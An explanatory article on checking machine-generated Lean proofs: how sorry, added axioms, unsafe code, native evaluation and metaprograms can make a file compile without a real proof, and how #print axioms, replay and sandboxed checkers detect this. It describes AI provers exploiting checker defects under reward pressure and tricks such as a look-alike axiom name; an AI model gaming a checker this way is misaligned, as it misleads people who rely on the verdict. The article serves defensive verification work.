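# Verifying machine-generated proofs in Lean: how sorry, unsafe declarations and added axioms are detected

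## How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in its formal language, and Lean checks the proofs mechanically. Mathematicians use it to formalise research mathematics, much of it built on a shared library called Mathlib, and engineers use it to prove that software meets a specification. It has also become a common way to check proofs written by language models, since a machine can check a proof however long or unreadable it is.

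Trust in a Lean proof rests on the kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs. The Lean Language Reference, the project's official manual, explains that the automation that finds proofs can contain bugs without endangering soundness, because every proof it finds must still pass the kernel. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, explains that the design lets readers trust a proof if they trust the checker, however the proof was found.

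That guarantee covers only proofs that the kernel has checked. People who run Lean on machine-generated proofs often see only that a file compiled, and a file can compile without containing a proof of the theorem it states.

### One theorem, from source text to .olean file

A small example, adapted from *Type Checking in Lean 4*, has one definition and one theorem:

```lean
def plusOne (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 1

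theorem plusOne_eq_succ (n : Nat) : plusOne n = n.succ := rfl
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `n.succ` is the successor of `n`. The theorem's statement comes before the `:=` and its proof comes after. The proof here is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that everything equals itself. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type, much as 3 is a term of type `Nat`. Proving the theorem therefore means building a term of the right type, and Lean checks the proof by checking that term's type.

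Lean handles the file one command at a time. The parser turns the theorem into a syntax tree. The elaborator, a much larger program than the kernel, expands any macros (shorthand for longer syntax) and translates the result into Lean's core language, which has no notation, implicit arguments or pattern matching. As it translates, it fills in what the author left out, such as which kind of addition `+` denotes and which object `rfl` should equate with itself. For this theorem it produces, in effect, the term `fun (n : Nat) => @rfl Nat (plusOne n)`, a function that takes any number `n` and returns a proof that `plusOne n` equals `plusOne n`.

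Most real proofs use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or transform the goal step by step. The elaborator runs these tactics, and they also produce a term, often a very large one. Tactics and macros are both metaprograms, which are Lean code that runs while Lean compiles a file. They can produce or alter declarations, the named definitions, theorems and axioms that make up a Lean development.

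The kernel now receives the theorem's name, its stated type and the term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it first checks that no earlier declaration has the same name, that the stated type really is a type, and that every variable in it has a binder. The kernel then works out the term's type for itself and gets "for all `n`, `plusOne n = plusOne n`". The stated type is "for all `n`, `plusOne n = n.succ`". The two differ as text, so the kernel tests whether they are definitionally equal, meaning that they are the same once it unfolds definitions and computes. It replaces `plusOne n` with `n + 1`, reduces that to `n.succ`, and finds that the two types match. If the stated type had been "for all `n`, `plusOne n = n.succ.succ`", the comparison would have failed. The elaborator would normally have reported that mismatch earlier, but the kernel does its own check in case the elaborator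 or a tactic is wrong.

Once the term passes, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its table of all the declarations it has accepted, including imported ones. A later proof can cite `plusOne_eq_succ` by name, and the kernel uses the theorem's type without rechecking its proof. When Lean reaches the end of the file, it writes the new declarations, with their proofs, to an .olean file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter, this file stores terms as they are laid out in memory, so Lean can import them into another file by mapping the .olean file directly into memory. This makes imports fast, but it also means that importing a theorem does not repeat the kernel's check.

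### What the kernel does not check

The kernel is small partly because it does not search for proofs or separately test that recursive functions terminate. The elaborator must rewrite recursion into a form that guarantees termination before the kernel checks it. The official kernel is written in C++, but its job is narrow enough that outside developers have reimplemented it. The first complete alternative for the current version of Lean, presented in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), is itself written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

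The kernel takes everything already in the environment as given, including axioms. An axiom is a constant declared with a type but without a term of that type. Since there is no proof to inspect, the kernel checks only that the declaration is well formed before admitting it. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter gives an example in which one line declares an axiom of type `False` and the next derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel accepts the derivation because 2 = 5 does follow from a falsehood.

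Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so that a person or a script can inspect the list. Banning all axioms would not work, because ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, and Lean cannot test in general whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. When the kernel accepts a proof, it has checked only that the term has the stated type given the current environment, including its axioms.

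The trusted code base is all the software that must be correct for a verdict to be believed. It includes at least the kernel, the operating system and the firmware. Trusting the verdict also requires assuming that the hardware works and that Lean's logic is sound. The compiler is part of the trusted code base only if a proof relies on running compiled code. Whether the elaborator and parser are part of it depends on how someone checks the proof. If they export the finished term and give it to a separate checker, they don't need to trust tactics, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*. If they accept the outcome of a build, they also rely on the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

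MIT lecture notes treat code from language models, like tactics and automation, as "untrusted search", of which only the resulting term matters. This is right about the term, but it doesn't cover the whole file, which contains a program as well as a proof.

### Why a successful build is weaker than a proof

Compiling a Lean file runs code from it. The elaborator's commands can perform arbitrary input and output, so code in the file can read and write other files or start other programs while Lean checks it. A file can use a tactic as soon as it has defined it, so a submitted proof can include its own metaprograms, which run in the same process as the kernel that checks the result.

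According to the manual's account of elaboration, Lean itself adds declarations to the environment only after the kernel has checked them, but the system is open enough that a metaprogram can, with some effort, insert one that the kernel never checked. Metaprograms can also add syntax that makes the familiar-looking text of a theorem elaborate to a different proposition. An attacker can also avoid both methods, because a program that takes over the machine during the build can forge any later report.

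Unfinished proofs are a far more common gap than deliberate tricks. Lean's placeholder `sorry` closes any goal, so people can outline a long argument and fill in the steps later. Using it produces a warning, "declaration uses 'sorry'", rather than an error, so a script that looks only for errors will count the unfinished theorem as proved. Even a reader who watches for warnings can miss the problem, because a theorem that cites an unfinished lemma still shows the usual signs of success if its own proof is complete.

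In a December post on the Lean community's forum, Dillies (2025) answered a question about how to check machine-generated proofs. Dillies recommended reading the statement and every definition behind it, looking for placeholders and odd metaprogramming, and checking that the theorem exists in Lean's environment. Dillies included the last check because an earlier bug had let a declaration fail silently, and the editor's proof display did not show that Lean had never added it.

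A goal can thus appear closed, without a genuine proof, in any of these ways:

- Placeholder: `sorry`, or a proof step that failed, leaves the axiom `sorryAx` where the proof should be.
- Added axiom: the file postulates the result, or something from which the result follows.
- Compiled code: Lean runs a compiled program to decide the proposition and admits the answer through an axiom, so an error in the compiler or in the program can pass for a proof.
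- Unchecked declaration: a metaprogram puts a theorem into the environment without sending it through the kernel.
- Altered statement: the proof is valid, but a changed definition, notation or hypothesis makes it a proof of something else.
- Kernel fault: the kernel itself accepts a term that does not have the stated type.

Kernel faults do occur. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a set of release notes in the Lean Language Reference, reports that Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which anything can be proved. The developers fixed it in that release. They judged that it gave attackers nothing new, because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. On that view, the bug added little risk,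 but a build that runs untrusted metaprograms in the kernel's process could accept a bad proof even without it.

The kernel has other known irregularities that, according to the manual, do not affect logical soundness. For example, definitional equality is not always transitive, and someone can construct input on which the checker never finishes. Such input is a nuisance for anyone who grades proofs in bulk, but it does not make the checker accept a false statement.

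### Honest and malicious submissions

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* (Lean 4.32.0-rc1 edition) distinguishes honest submissions from malicious ones. An honest submission aims to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and its tactics may contain bugs, but it may not contain code whose only evident purpose is to get around the system, such as a setting that switches off the kernel's check. A malicious submission contains code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The chapter classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

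They do not explain that choice in the chapter. It need not imply that a model intends to deceive anyone. A plausible reason is that rewarding a model whenever a checker returns "accepted" encourages any output that gets that result, whether it is a valid proof or exploits a defect in the checker. A person making an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger an obscure defect, but a search that makes millions of attempts might. The consequences for someone who relies on the result are the same whether or not the model intended to deceive.

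The chapter also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Renaming `plusOne` to `plusTwo` throughout the example above, while leaving its definition as `x + 1`, doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the theorem. The proof is still valid, but a reader who trusts the name will misunderstand what it proves. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes more deceptive versions, in which someone redefines a concept deep in the dependencies where no referee will look, or uses look-alike characters to hide a changed definition. A minimal kernel doesn't protect against these because every declaration in them is logically valid.

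Lean's developers describe four checks of a proof's validity, each stricter than the last. The first is the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem; a build with no errors or warnings gives the same assurance. The second is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. The third, lean4checker, runs the stored declarations through the kernel again. The fourth, Comparator, builds the submission in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the code can access), replays the exported proof outside the sandbox with one or more independent kernels, and compares the proved statement with a trusted challenge file.

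Each step drops an assumption the previous one needed. The check marks are meaningful only if whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest and no unsound axiom is used. Printing the axioms removes the second assumption. Replay no longer assumes that metaprograms left the environment unaltered, but it still assumes that nobody has compromised the machine or used Lean's extensible syntax to change the statement's meaning. Comparator removes those assumptions too, provided that its sandbox works, its code is correct, no single bug affects every kernel in use, Lean's logic is sound, and the challenge file states the right theorem.

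The developers consider this last level necessary only in high-risk settings. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples, and the newer one adds "unaligned AI". It is less clear whether this level is necessary in the ordinary case of an unread proof from a commercial model that nobody regards as hostile. The chapter's definition classes such a proof as malicious, and all the weaker checks depend on the code being written in some degree of good faith. A person can read the file and satisfy themselves that it contains no suspicious metaprogramming, and the proof then no longer counts as unreviewed. That is feasible for a handful of proofs, but not for a pipeline that collects thousands a day, which needs the stricter check.

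## Finding sorry and added axioms with #print axioms

In *detecting sorry*, Buzzard (2018) asked the Lean community's forum how to find an unfinished step that a definition of an affine scheme, an object from algebraic geometry, depended on. The definition used a chain of three others, the last of which contained `sorry`. Buzzard had expected the editor to show this. Another user, Patrick Massot, replied that building the project would reveal it. A build prints a warning for each unfinished declaration, but the reader still has to work out which theorems depend on it. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, shows whether that theorem depends on an unfinished declaration. It is the oldest of the checks described here, and several later tools still run some form of it.

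### How a missing proof becomes an axiom

The kernel accepts only complete terms, so Lean puts the axiom `sorryAx` where a missing proof should be. According to the Lean Language Reference, `sorryAx` supplies an element of any type, so it can be used to prove any proposition, true or false.

An author can introduce `sorryAx` by writing `sorry` or `admit`, which is another name for the same tactic. When a proof step fails, Lean also reports the error, fills the hole with `sorryAx` and continues, so that the author can see any errors in the rest of the file. The axiom's `synthetic` argument is true if Lean inserted the placeholder after an error and false if the author wrote it.

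When a proof step fails, Lean reports an error but does not normally add the `sorry` warning, so a script that looks only for that warning can miss the failure. The finished term contains `sorryAx` whether or not the warning appears.

Lean warns about a declaration only if `sorryAx` appears in that declaration's own type or value. A later theorem that cites an unfinished lemma contains the lemma's name but not its proof, so Lean prints no warning for the theorem. This is convenient for authors, because one unfinished lemma that much of a library depends on could otherwise trigger thousands of warnings. A file can also silence the warning with `#guard_msgs`, a command for testing Lean's output that has a documented setting for discarding warnings.

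### How Lean collects the list

The function behind `#print axioms` needs very little bookkeeping. An older version of its documentation, *Lean.Util.CollectAxioms*, shows a set of names already visited, an array of axioms found so far, and a recursive function called `collect` that reads the environment. It works like this:

1. Start with the theorem's name, an empty set of visited names and an empty list of axioms.
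2. If the name is already in the visited set, go no further with it. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Look the name up in the environment. If it belongs to an axiom, add it to the list.
4. Find every constant that occurs in the declaration's type and, if it has one, in its value. For a theorem, the value is the proof.
5. Go back to step 2 with each of those constants.
6. When no unvisited constants remain, return the list.

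The visited set keeps the search fast, because a theorem in a large library may reach the same basic lemma by thousands of routes. The search continues beyond the current file into the imported libraries until it reaches declarations that have no further dependencies.

An earlier version of `#print axioms` missed any axiom that appeared only in the types of other axioms, because it recorded each axiom's name without checking the constants in its type. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe the fix and one consequence of the bug. The list for a theorem proved by native evaluation (running compiled code) could omit the axiom that marks trust in the compiler.

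### A worked example

In this file the first lemma is false and has no proof:

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n = 0 := by sorry

theorem second (a b : Nat) : a = b :=
  (helper a).trans (helper b).symm

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := second 1 2

#print axioms one_eq_two
```

The lemma `helper` states that every natural number is zero. The theorem `second` uses it to prove that any two natural numbers are equal, and `one_eq_two` applies `second` to 1 and 2. Lean compiles the file and prints only one warning, at `helper`, because the proofs of the other two theorems are complete, given the results they cite.

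The final command starts at `one_eq_two`, whose proof uses `second`. The proof of `second` uses `helper` and two ordinary facts about equality that depend on no axioms. The proof of `helper` contains `sorryAx`, so Lean records it and prints `'one_eq_two' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]`.

Now suppose the author replaces the first line with a declared axiom and leaves the rest alone:

```lean
axiom helper (n : Nat) : n = 0
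```

The file is no more convincing than before, but the warning has gone. The table compares the two versions.

| Declaration | Message with `sorry` | Axioms listed with `sorry` | Message with `axiom` | Axioms listed with `axiom` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `helper` | declaration uses 'sorry' | `[sorryAx]` | none | `[helper]` |
| `second` | none | `[sorryAx]` | none | `[helper]` |
| `one_eq_two` | none | `[sorryAx]` | none | `[helper]` |

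A pipeline that rejects files with errors or warnings would reject the first version and accept the second. The axiom list exposes both.

An axiom declared in this way can be an honest placeholder for an unfinished proof. Dvořák (2022), in *Alias for sorry*, wanted `#print axioms` to show which of several unfinished steps a theorem relied on. The command can't distinguish between uses of `sorry`, because they all become the same `sorryAx`. Reid Barton suggested turning each unproved lemma into an axiom of the same type, so that each has its own name in the list. Kyle Miller pointed out a drawback, which is that `sorry` produces a warning but, as far as Miller knew, nobody could make a new axiom do the same.

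When the list contains an unwelcome axiom, a command in Batteries, an add-on library for Lean, can find where it came in. The command, documented in *Batteries.Tactic.PrintDependents*, takes the names of the axioms to avoid and prints every theorem in the file that depends on them. For each one, it also prints which of the theorems that theorem refers to directly bring in the dependence.

### The three standard axioms

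An empty list is rare in ordinary mathematics, so the reader needs to know which entries are harmless. The Lean Language Reference gives three:

- `propext`, propositional extensionality: if two propositions each imply the other, they are equal. In symbols, `(a ↔ b) → a = b`. A proof can then replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, this axiom supplies one. In symbols, `Nonempty α → α`. It gives no method for computing the element.
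- `Quot.sound`: if a relation `r` holds between `a` and `b`, they become equal in the quotient by `r`, the type that results from treating related elements as the same.

Lecture notes from Lean Forward, a research project on Lean, explain what these axioms make possible. Lean's choice axiom implies the usual axiom of choice and the law of excluded middle, which holds that every proposition is either true or false. Lean constructs the integers and the real numbers as quotients. Without these axioms, much of the mathematics in a university course would need different proofs or could not be proved at all.

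An axiom's usefulness is not enough reason to allow it, because an inconsistent axiom can be used to prove anything. The manual describes the three allowed axioms as known to be consistent. More exactly, they cannot lead to a contradiction in Lean unless standard set theory, extended with certain very large infinite sets, is also contradictory. An axiom added in a submitted proof does not come with such an argument for its consistency.

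Proofs differ in which of the three standard axioms they use. *Examples of distinct "axiom sets"* (Colboubrani, 2025) contains examples that depend on no axioms, on `propext` alone, on `Quot.sound` alone, and on all three. Even a short proof can depend on all three if it uses excluded middle, which Lean derives from choice, `propext` and `Quot.sound`. A checker should therefore test whether the listed axioms are a subset of the standard three.

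### Turning the list into a rule

A list of permitted axioms (an allowlist) is safer than a list of forbidden ones (a blocklist), because anyone can declare an axiom under a new name. Tools can also generate axiom names that nobody could have listed in advance. Since Lean 4.29, the tactic `native_decide`, which relies on native evaluation, has created a separate axiom for each computation.

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that uses machine learning to score how well a product matches the parts of a patent claim, and Lean to certify the calculations that follow. A careless program could generate a certificate by closing every proof obligation with `sorry`, and the kernel would accept it. The system therefore accepts a certificate only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond the standard three.

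The right allowlist depends on the subject. Brasca (2025), in *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, was formalising synthetic differential geometry, which conflicts with classical logic, and so needed to exclude `Classical.choice` while keeping one special axiom. Sebastian Ullrich suggested nanoda, an independent checker that reads a `permitted_axioms` list from its configuration. Brasca thought learning to use an outside checker would be harder than inspecting the last theorem by hand, and eventually used a linter (a program that flags suspect code during compilation) that reports dependence on choice.

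Authors can also pin the expected list of axioms in their own project by wrapping `#print axioms` in `#guard_msgs` together with the expected output, as the manual recommends. If a library update brings in a new axiom, the output changes and the build fails. This protects a maintainer against unexpected changes in other projects, but gives little protection against the file's author, who can edit the expected output.

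A pipeline also has to read the right part of the result. According to Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026), the `check` tool in AXLE, a web service for checking and transforming Lean code, has reported placeholders and disallowed axioms as warnings since July 2026, while its `okay` field shows only whether the file compiled. A client that reads only `okay` will therefore miss both problems. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool, which compares a submission with a given statement, fails a proof that relies on a disallowed axiom.

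Allowlist checks can also reject valid proofs. Lean's newer module system can import a theorem without its proof, which makes the theorem look just like an axiom from the importing file. Until a fix in July 2026, `verify_proof` could treat imported modules as disallowed axioms and reject sound submissions.

### Why searching the text is weaker

Searching the source for the words "sorry" and "axiom" is not a substitute for the `#print axioms` listing, because the search can flag an acceptable proof and miss an unacceptable one. It is, however, nearly instant and, unlike a build, does not execute any submitted code.

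A text search for `sorry` and `axiom` rejects valid files because the words also have harmless uses. A comment may mention the axiom of choice or explain that the author removed a `sorry` from an earlier draft. A lemma's name may include either word.

It also passes bad ones, because `admit` contains neither word and a failed proof step leaves `sorryAx` in the term but nothing in the source. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) mentions AI developers who were surprised to find that `sorry` has synonyms, and guesses that they found out when their training collapsed. Adding the synonyms to the search would not be enough, because a macro or other metaprogram can produce a declaration whose text appears nowhere in the file. The placeholder may also be in an imported file that was not searched.

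AXLE has a tool that lists a file's declarations and their dependencies. Users can tell it to skip elaboration and resolve names as they appear in the source text. Axiom Math warns that in this mode the tool misses constants that tactics, notation or macros introduce, which could include a placeholder or an added axiom.

Even a tool that reads elaborated terms must follow every reference, because Lean often splits one definition into several declarations, for instance when the definition contains a local recursive function. Until version 1.9.0, the same AXLE tool looked for `sorry` only in a declaration's own type and body, so it missed placeholders in the auxiliary declarations. `#print axioms` finds them because it searches recursively and the main declaration refers to the auxiliary ones by name.

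### The 2023 discussion of cheating

In *Cheating detection in Lean?*, Baliuka (2023) imagined a dishonest person who claims a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is in a file that may be millions of lines long. The victim reads only a short second file, which imports the first and cites its result. Baliuka asked the forum for a complete list of ways to cheat and started the list with added axioms, macros, a redefined Riemann hypothesis, a tampered copy of Mathlib, a mistake in Mathlib's own definition and a bug in the kernel.

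Johan Commelin confirmed that `#print axioms` was the way to detect added axioms. Jason Yuen then showed how a person could misread its output. Yuen declared a false axiom whose name looked like `propext` but had a Greek omicron in place of the Latin "o", and used it to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The command correctly listed the axiom, but a reader comparing the output with the three standard axioms by eye would probably have approved it.

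As Yuen noted, the trick would not work on a computer, which can distinguish the two letters. A program should therefore compare the names, and it should require the complete name to match exactly, not just begin with `propext` or resemble it. If a checker permits axioms other than the standard ones, the name alone is weak evidence, because a submission might give a familiar name to a different claim. AXLE has an option that permits axioms declared in the problem statement, and it requires the submission to declare each one it uses with the same name and type.

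Other replies in the thread went beyond axioms. Eric Wieser warned that the imported file could run arbitrary C code as Lean loaded it, and so might interfere with the memory the kernel was using. To deal with macros, Wieser suggested loading the file from a separate Lean program and extracting the proof from there. Jason Rute proposed exporting the finished term to an outside checker. Yuen tried the export command that Rute gave, but Lean 4 rejected it because it belonged to the previous version of Lean. Rute could only point to a separate tool that might replace it. In September 2023, experienced users roughly agreed on what a safe check would involve, but a newcomer could not easily run one.

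### What a clean list leaves open

*Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), a page of course notes, explains that `#print axioms` examines the stored proof from outside Lean's logic. Nobody can state "this proof uses no axioms" as a proposition inside Lean and have the kernel check it. An ordinary program produces the axiom list, and a bug in that program can make the list wrong.

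In 2025, Lean 4.19.0 changed how Lean processes proofs in parallel, and for a time the collector behind `#print axioms` looked names up in the kernel's version of the environment, which could lack a declaration that the rest of Lean already displayed. In the thread Rute started, Thomas Zhu explained that the collector silently skipped any such declaration. If an error had kept a theorem out of the kernel's environment, `#print axioms` could report that it depended on no axioms. Lean's developers fixed the fault soon afterwards. The original error message had still appeared, so a careful build would have failed, but Zhu worried that a later exploit might suppress the message.

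A submission can also contain code written to interfere with the command. Many scripts append `#print axioms` to the end of a submission and read the output, but every metaprogram in the file has already run by then. Niels Voss observed in the same discussion that such code can change the behaviour of `#print axioms`. Moving the command to a clean file that imports the submission removes some of the danger, but not all of it, because, as Mario Carneiro pointed out, a file can contain initialisation code that Lean runs when another file imports it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) likewise describes running a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process as "already known to be unsafe".

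Even if nobody has tampered with it, `#print axioms` can miss an invalid proof because it collects axiom names without checking whether a proof has the type its theorem states. If a metaprogram has inserted an unchecked theorem whose bogus proof mentions no axioms, the list will be empty, and only replay can find the problem.

### The requests of May 2025

The official checker, lean4checker, replayed proofs but did not reject added axioms. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser (2025) asked on 2 May for an option to forbid all axioms except the standard three, and especially to forbid `sorry`. Users had just found invalid proofs in the published output of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover. Wieser thought the option would help with some of those problems and serve as a sanity check for Mathlib. The forum member GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify, an unofficial tool built on lean4checker,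 already raised an error for nonstandard axioms. Zhu objected that SafeVerify relied on the collector that had just proved unreliable.

Five days later Rute made a broader proposal for an officially supported checker that would report the axioms behind each declaration instead of a single yes or no, because some projects use extra axioms legitimately. Some problems in the benchmark CombiBench, for example, include them. Rute did not want the checker to depend on `#print axioms`, which Rute regarded as user-interface code that might have bugs. If the checker missed an axiom, Rute wanted the developers to treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug.

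Carneiro disagreed, and thought it was a mistake to discourage use of the collector. As far as Carneiro knew, the code was correct on any environment the kernel would construct and misbehaved only on malformed ones. Replaying the declarations before running the collector would rule out malformed environments. GasStationManager explained that SafeVerify already did this, so the fault Zhu had described did not undermine its verdicts. Zhu withdrew the objection to SafeVerify but still wanted the collector verified.

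Zhu's suggestion for doing so would bring the list back within the kernel's reach. Suppose a theorem proves `C`, and the collector reports that it depends on added axioms stating `A₁` to `Aₙ`. A tool could then turn each reported axiom into a hypothesis, producing a proof of

`A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ → C`

and hand it to a checker that allows only the standard three. If the collector had overlooked an axiom, the new proof would still refer to it and the checker would reject the proof. A mistake in the collector would then cause a rejection, where at present it can let an unproved theorem through.

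## Unsafe declarations and proofs by compiled code

The axiom list also shows whether a proof relies on the output of a compiled program. Lean's kernel uses most definitions to check proofs, and its compiler turns them into programs. Both usually work from the same source text, but some keywords and annotations let an author give the compiler different code from what the kernel uses. A proof that relies on running such a program can be trusted only if the compiled code matches the kernel's definition.

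### Five ways to separate the program from the logic

Most of the definitions below come from The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions*, and each has an ordinary, harmless use.

- `partial` lets an author define a recursive function without showing that it terminates. The kernel checks that the body would have the right type if Lean's logic allowed such recursion, and that the return type has at least one element. It then discards the body and keeps the name and type. The manual's example finds the next prime after a given number by testing candidates. The search always ends, because there are infinitely many primes, but the author doesn't have to prove that.
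- `opaque` introduces a constant that the kernel never unfolds. Its type must also have at least one element. An author can use it to give safe code access to something the logic cannot describe, such as a function that prints a value's address in memory.
- `unsafe` lifts nearly every restriction. Unsafe code can recurse without limit, treat a value of one type as if it had another, or look at where a value sits in memory. A function that compares two large trees can use this to test whether they are the same object, and skip the full comparison if they are.
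- `implemented_by` tells the compiler to run a different Lean function in place of the one the author defined. In one example, a function takes a list of numbers that each carry a proof of being below some limit, and strips the proofs off one by one. Compiled programs store both kinds of list identically, so the replacement returns the list unchanged.
- `extern` links a Lean declaration to a function from outside Lean, usually one written in C. Lean does this for floating-point addition.

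In *Understanding partial*, Rossel (2021) asked why an ordinary function may call a `partial` one. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, explained that Lean puts the recursion in an auxiliary unsafe definition, then declares an opaque constant implemented by that definition. The caller refers only to the constant.

The compiler can run a function without trouble even when the kernel has very little information about it. Jiang (2024), in *What does `opaque` do?*, asked about Lean's floating-point type, which was then opaque, so nobody could prove much about it. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.33 gave the type a logical model, which the developers validated against the compiled version on a set of test cases. Those tests are good evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

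### Why a theorem cannot use unsafe code

Type Checking in Lean 4 gives the example `unsafe def y : Nat := y` in its section *Unsafe declarations*, which defines a number as itself. The same pattern applied to a proposition would be a proof that assumes its own conclusion. An unsafe cast could also turn a proof of `True` into a proof of `False`. The kernel therefore rejects any theorem that refers to an unsafe definition, and Lean does not let authors mark a theorem as unsafe. Wrapping the unsafe definition in another one doesn't avoid this, because anything that refers to an unsafe definition must itself be unsafe.

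Tactics can use unsafe code because they only produce proofs. Aesop, a library that searches for proofs automatically, organises part of its program around a data type that Lean's logic forbids, so its developers marked the type unsafe. The terms that Aesop sends to the kernel do not contain that type, so users don't have to trust Aesop. If an exported file did contain the unsafe type, a properly written checker would reject it.

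The `unsafe` marker is not a general label for untrustworthy code. The Lean Language Reference notes that the marker on a function in Lean's programming interface has no bearing on whether someone can use that function dishonestly. Aesop's data type is marked `unsafe` but does no harm. A metaprogram that inserts an unchecked theorem may not need any function with the marker. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify_proof* lists the use of an unsafe function among the tool's errors. This rule is reasonable for competition mathematics, where a proof has little reason to use such a function, but a file can pass the check and still contain a dishonest proof.

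Apart from malicious code that corrupts Lean's own data, the one general way unsafe code can affect a proof is through `implemented_by`, which lets an author substitute an unsafe function for a safe one when the program runs. The kernel still uses the safe original when it checks proofs, so the substitution is harmless to the logic unless a proof relies on the program's output, as it does with native evaluation.

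### How decide and native_decide work

Both tactics apply to propositions that an algorithm can settle. Lean calls such a proposition decidable. For each one it needs a decision procedure, a function that returns either `isTrue` with a proof of the proposition or `isFalse` with a proof of its negation. Here are two such propositions:

```lean
theorem small : ∀ n < 20, n * n < 400 := by decide

theorem large : ∀ n < 10000, n * n < 100000000 := by native_decide
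```

To prove `small`, Lean searches its library for a decision procedure that fits the goal and finds one that handles statements about all numbers below a limit by testing each in turn. The elaborator evaluates this procedure symbolically, unfolding definitions until it reaches `isTrue h` or `isFalse h`. If the result is `isTrue h`, then `h` is the proof. The kernel repeats the evaluation when it checks the finished term, so an error in the elaborator's evaluation cannot get a false theorem accepted. With the variant `decide +kernel`, only the kernel does the evaluation, so it happens once.

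Symbolic evaluation is slow and sometimes gets stuck, especially on functions whose recursion needs a separate termination argument. Its speed also depends on the types used. In *Trusting native_decide*, a discussion that began with Voss (2025), Mario Carneiro explained that the kernel uses GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, for arithmetic on Lean's built-in natural numbers. Arithmetic on an identical type with another name would be extremely slow, because the kernel would have to count by ones.

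For `large`, Lean replaces symbolic evaluation with an ordinary program run:

1. Lean finds the decision procedure, as before.
2. It turns the goal into a Boolean computation that returns `true` if the proposition holds.
3. The compiler translates the computation into executable code, applying every `implemented_by` and `extern` replacement along the way.
4. Lean runs the code. If the answer is `false`, the tactic fails.
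5. If the answer is `true`, Lean admits the statement that the computation equals `true` through an axiom. An ordinary lemma then gives the original proposition.

The tactic can also be written as `decide +native`. According to Böving, it is faster by several orders of magnitude. However, the run produces only the answer `true`, with no record of the steps for the kernel to check.

### What the answer rests on

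A proof by `decide` needs only the kernel and what the kernel already depends on. Native evaluation adds several things to the trusted code base:

- the compiler, including the tools that turn its output into executable code;
- the runtime, which contains low-level C code for tasks such as managing memory;
- every `implemented_by` and `extern` annotation that the computation reaches, each of which amounts to a claim that the replacement behaves like the original.

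Lean's documentation for `implemented_by` states that Lean does not check whether a function and its replacement are equivalent, and that a wrong replacement makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`. In that respect, a replacement annotation can do as much damage as an added axiom. Before Lean 4.29, the axiom list did not show which annotations a proof had used, and it still does not.

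The documentation recommends a safer annotation, `csimp`, which requires a proof that the two functions are equal. `csimp` doesn't work for unsafe replacements. The equality proof can also depend on axioms, and Carneiro has pointed out that an auditor would have to trace those separately.

Carneiro argued in *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) that trusting native evaluation means trusting an unbounded set of compiler extensions, since any library or submission can add more. On this view, the axiom for native evaluation is useful mainly when a checker confirms that it is absent. Carneiro supported the argument with a proof of a false theorem whose definitions all looked normal afterwards, which showed that an auditor cannot always tell from the finished file what the compiled program did. An allowlist of the three standard axioms would still have rejected the proof, because its axioms included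 the one for native evaluation.

Carneiro said that even the replacements in Lean's own core library are definitely not all consistent with the logic, and pointed to functions that perform input and output. For pure functions, Carneiro knew of no obvious counterexample beyond those already mentioned in the thread. A restricted form of native evaluation might therefore be possible, but nobody in the thread had a plan for proving one correct.

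None of this affects ordinary proofs about programs, such as a proof that a sorting function always returns a sorted list. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the compiler matters for such proofs only to someone who also wants to trust the executable.

### bv_decide

The tactic `bv_decide` proves statements about Booleans and bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits such as a processor's 64-bit numbers. Engineers use such statements to verify software. Like `native_decide`, `bv_decide` relies on native evaluation, but in a more limited way.

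According to Lean's documentation, the `bv_decide` tactic assumes that the goal is false and simplifies the hypotheses. It then translates them into a circuit of logic gates (bit-blasting) and turns the circuit into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula. If the solver finds one, the tactic stops and shows it as a counterexample. If none exists, the solver produces a certificate proving this, and a checker written in Lean verifies it. Lean's developers have proved the checker correct, so nobody has to trust the solver.

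That proof also means nobody has to trust the checker's source code. The weak point is that Lean runs the checker as a compiled program and accepts its answer through an axiom. Böving explained that the kernel could not run the checker at a practical speed. The computation also repeats the bit-blasting, which uses hash tables with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Certificates can reach hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes.

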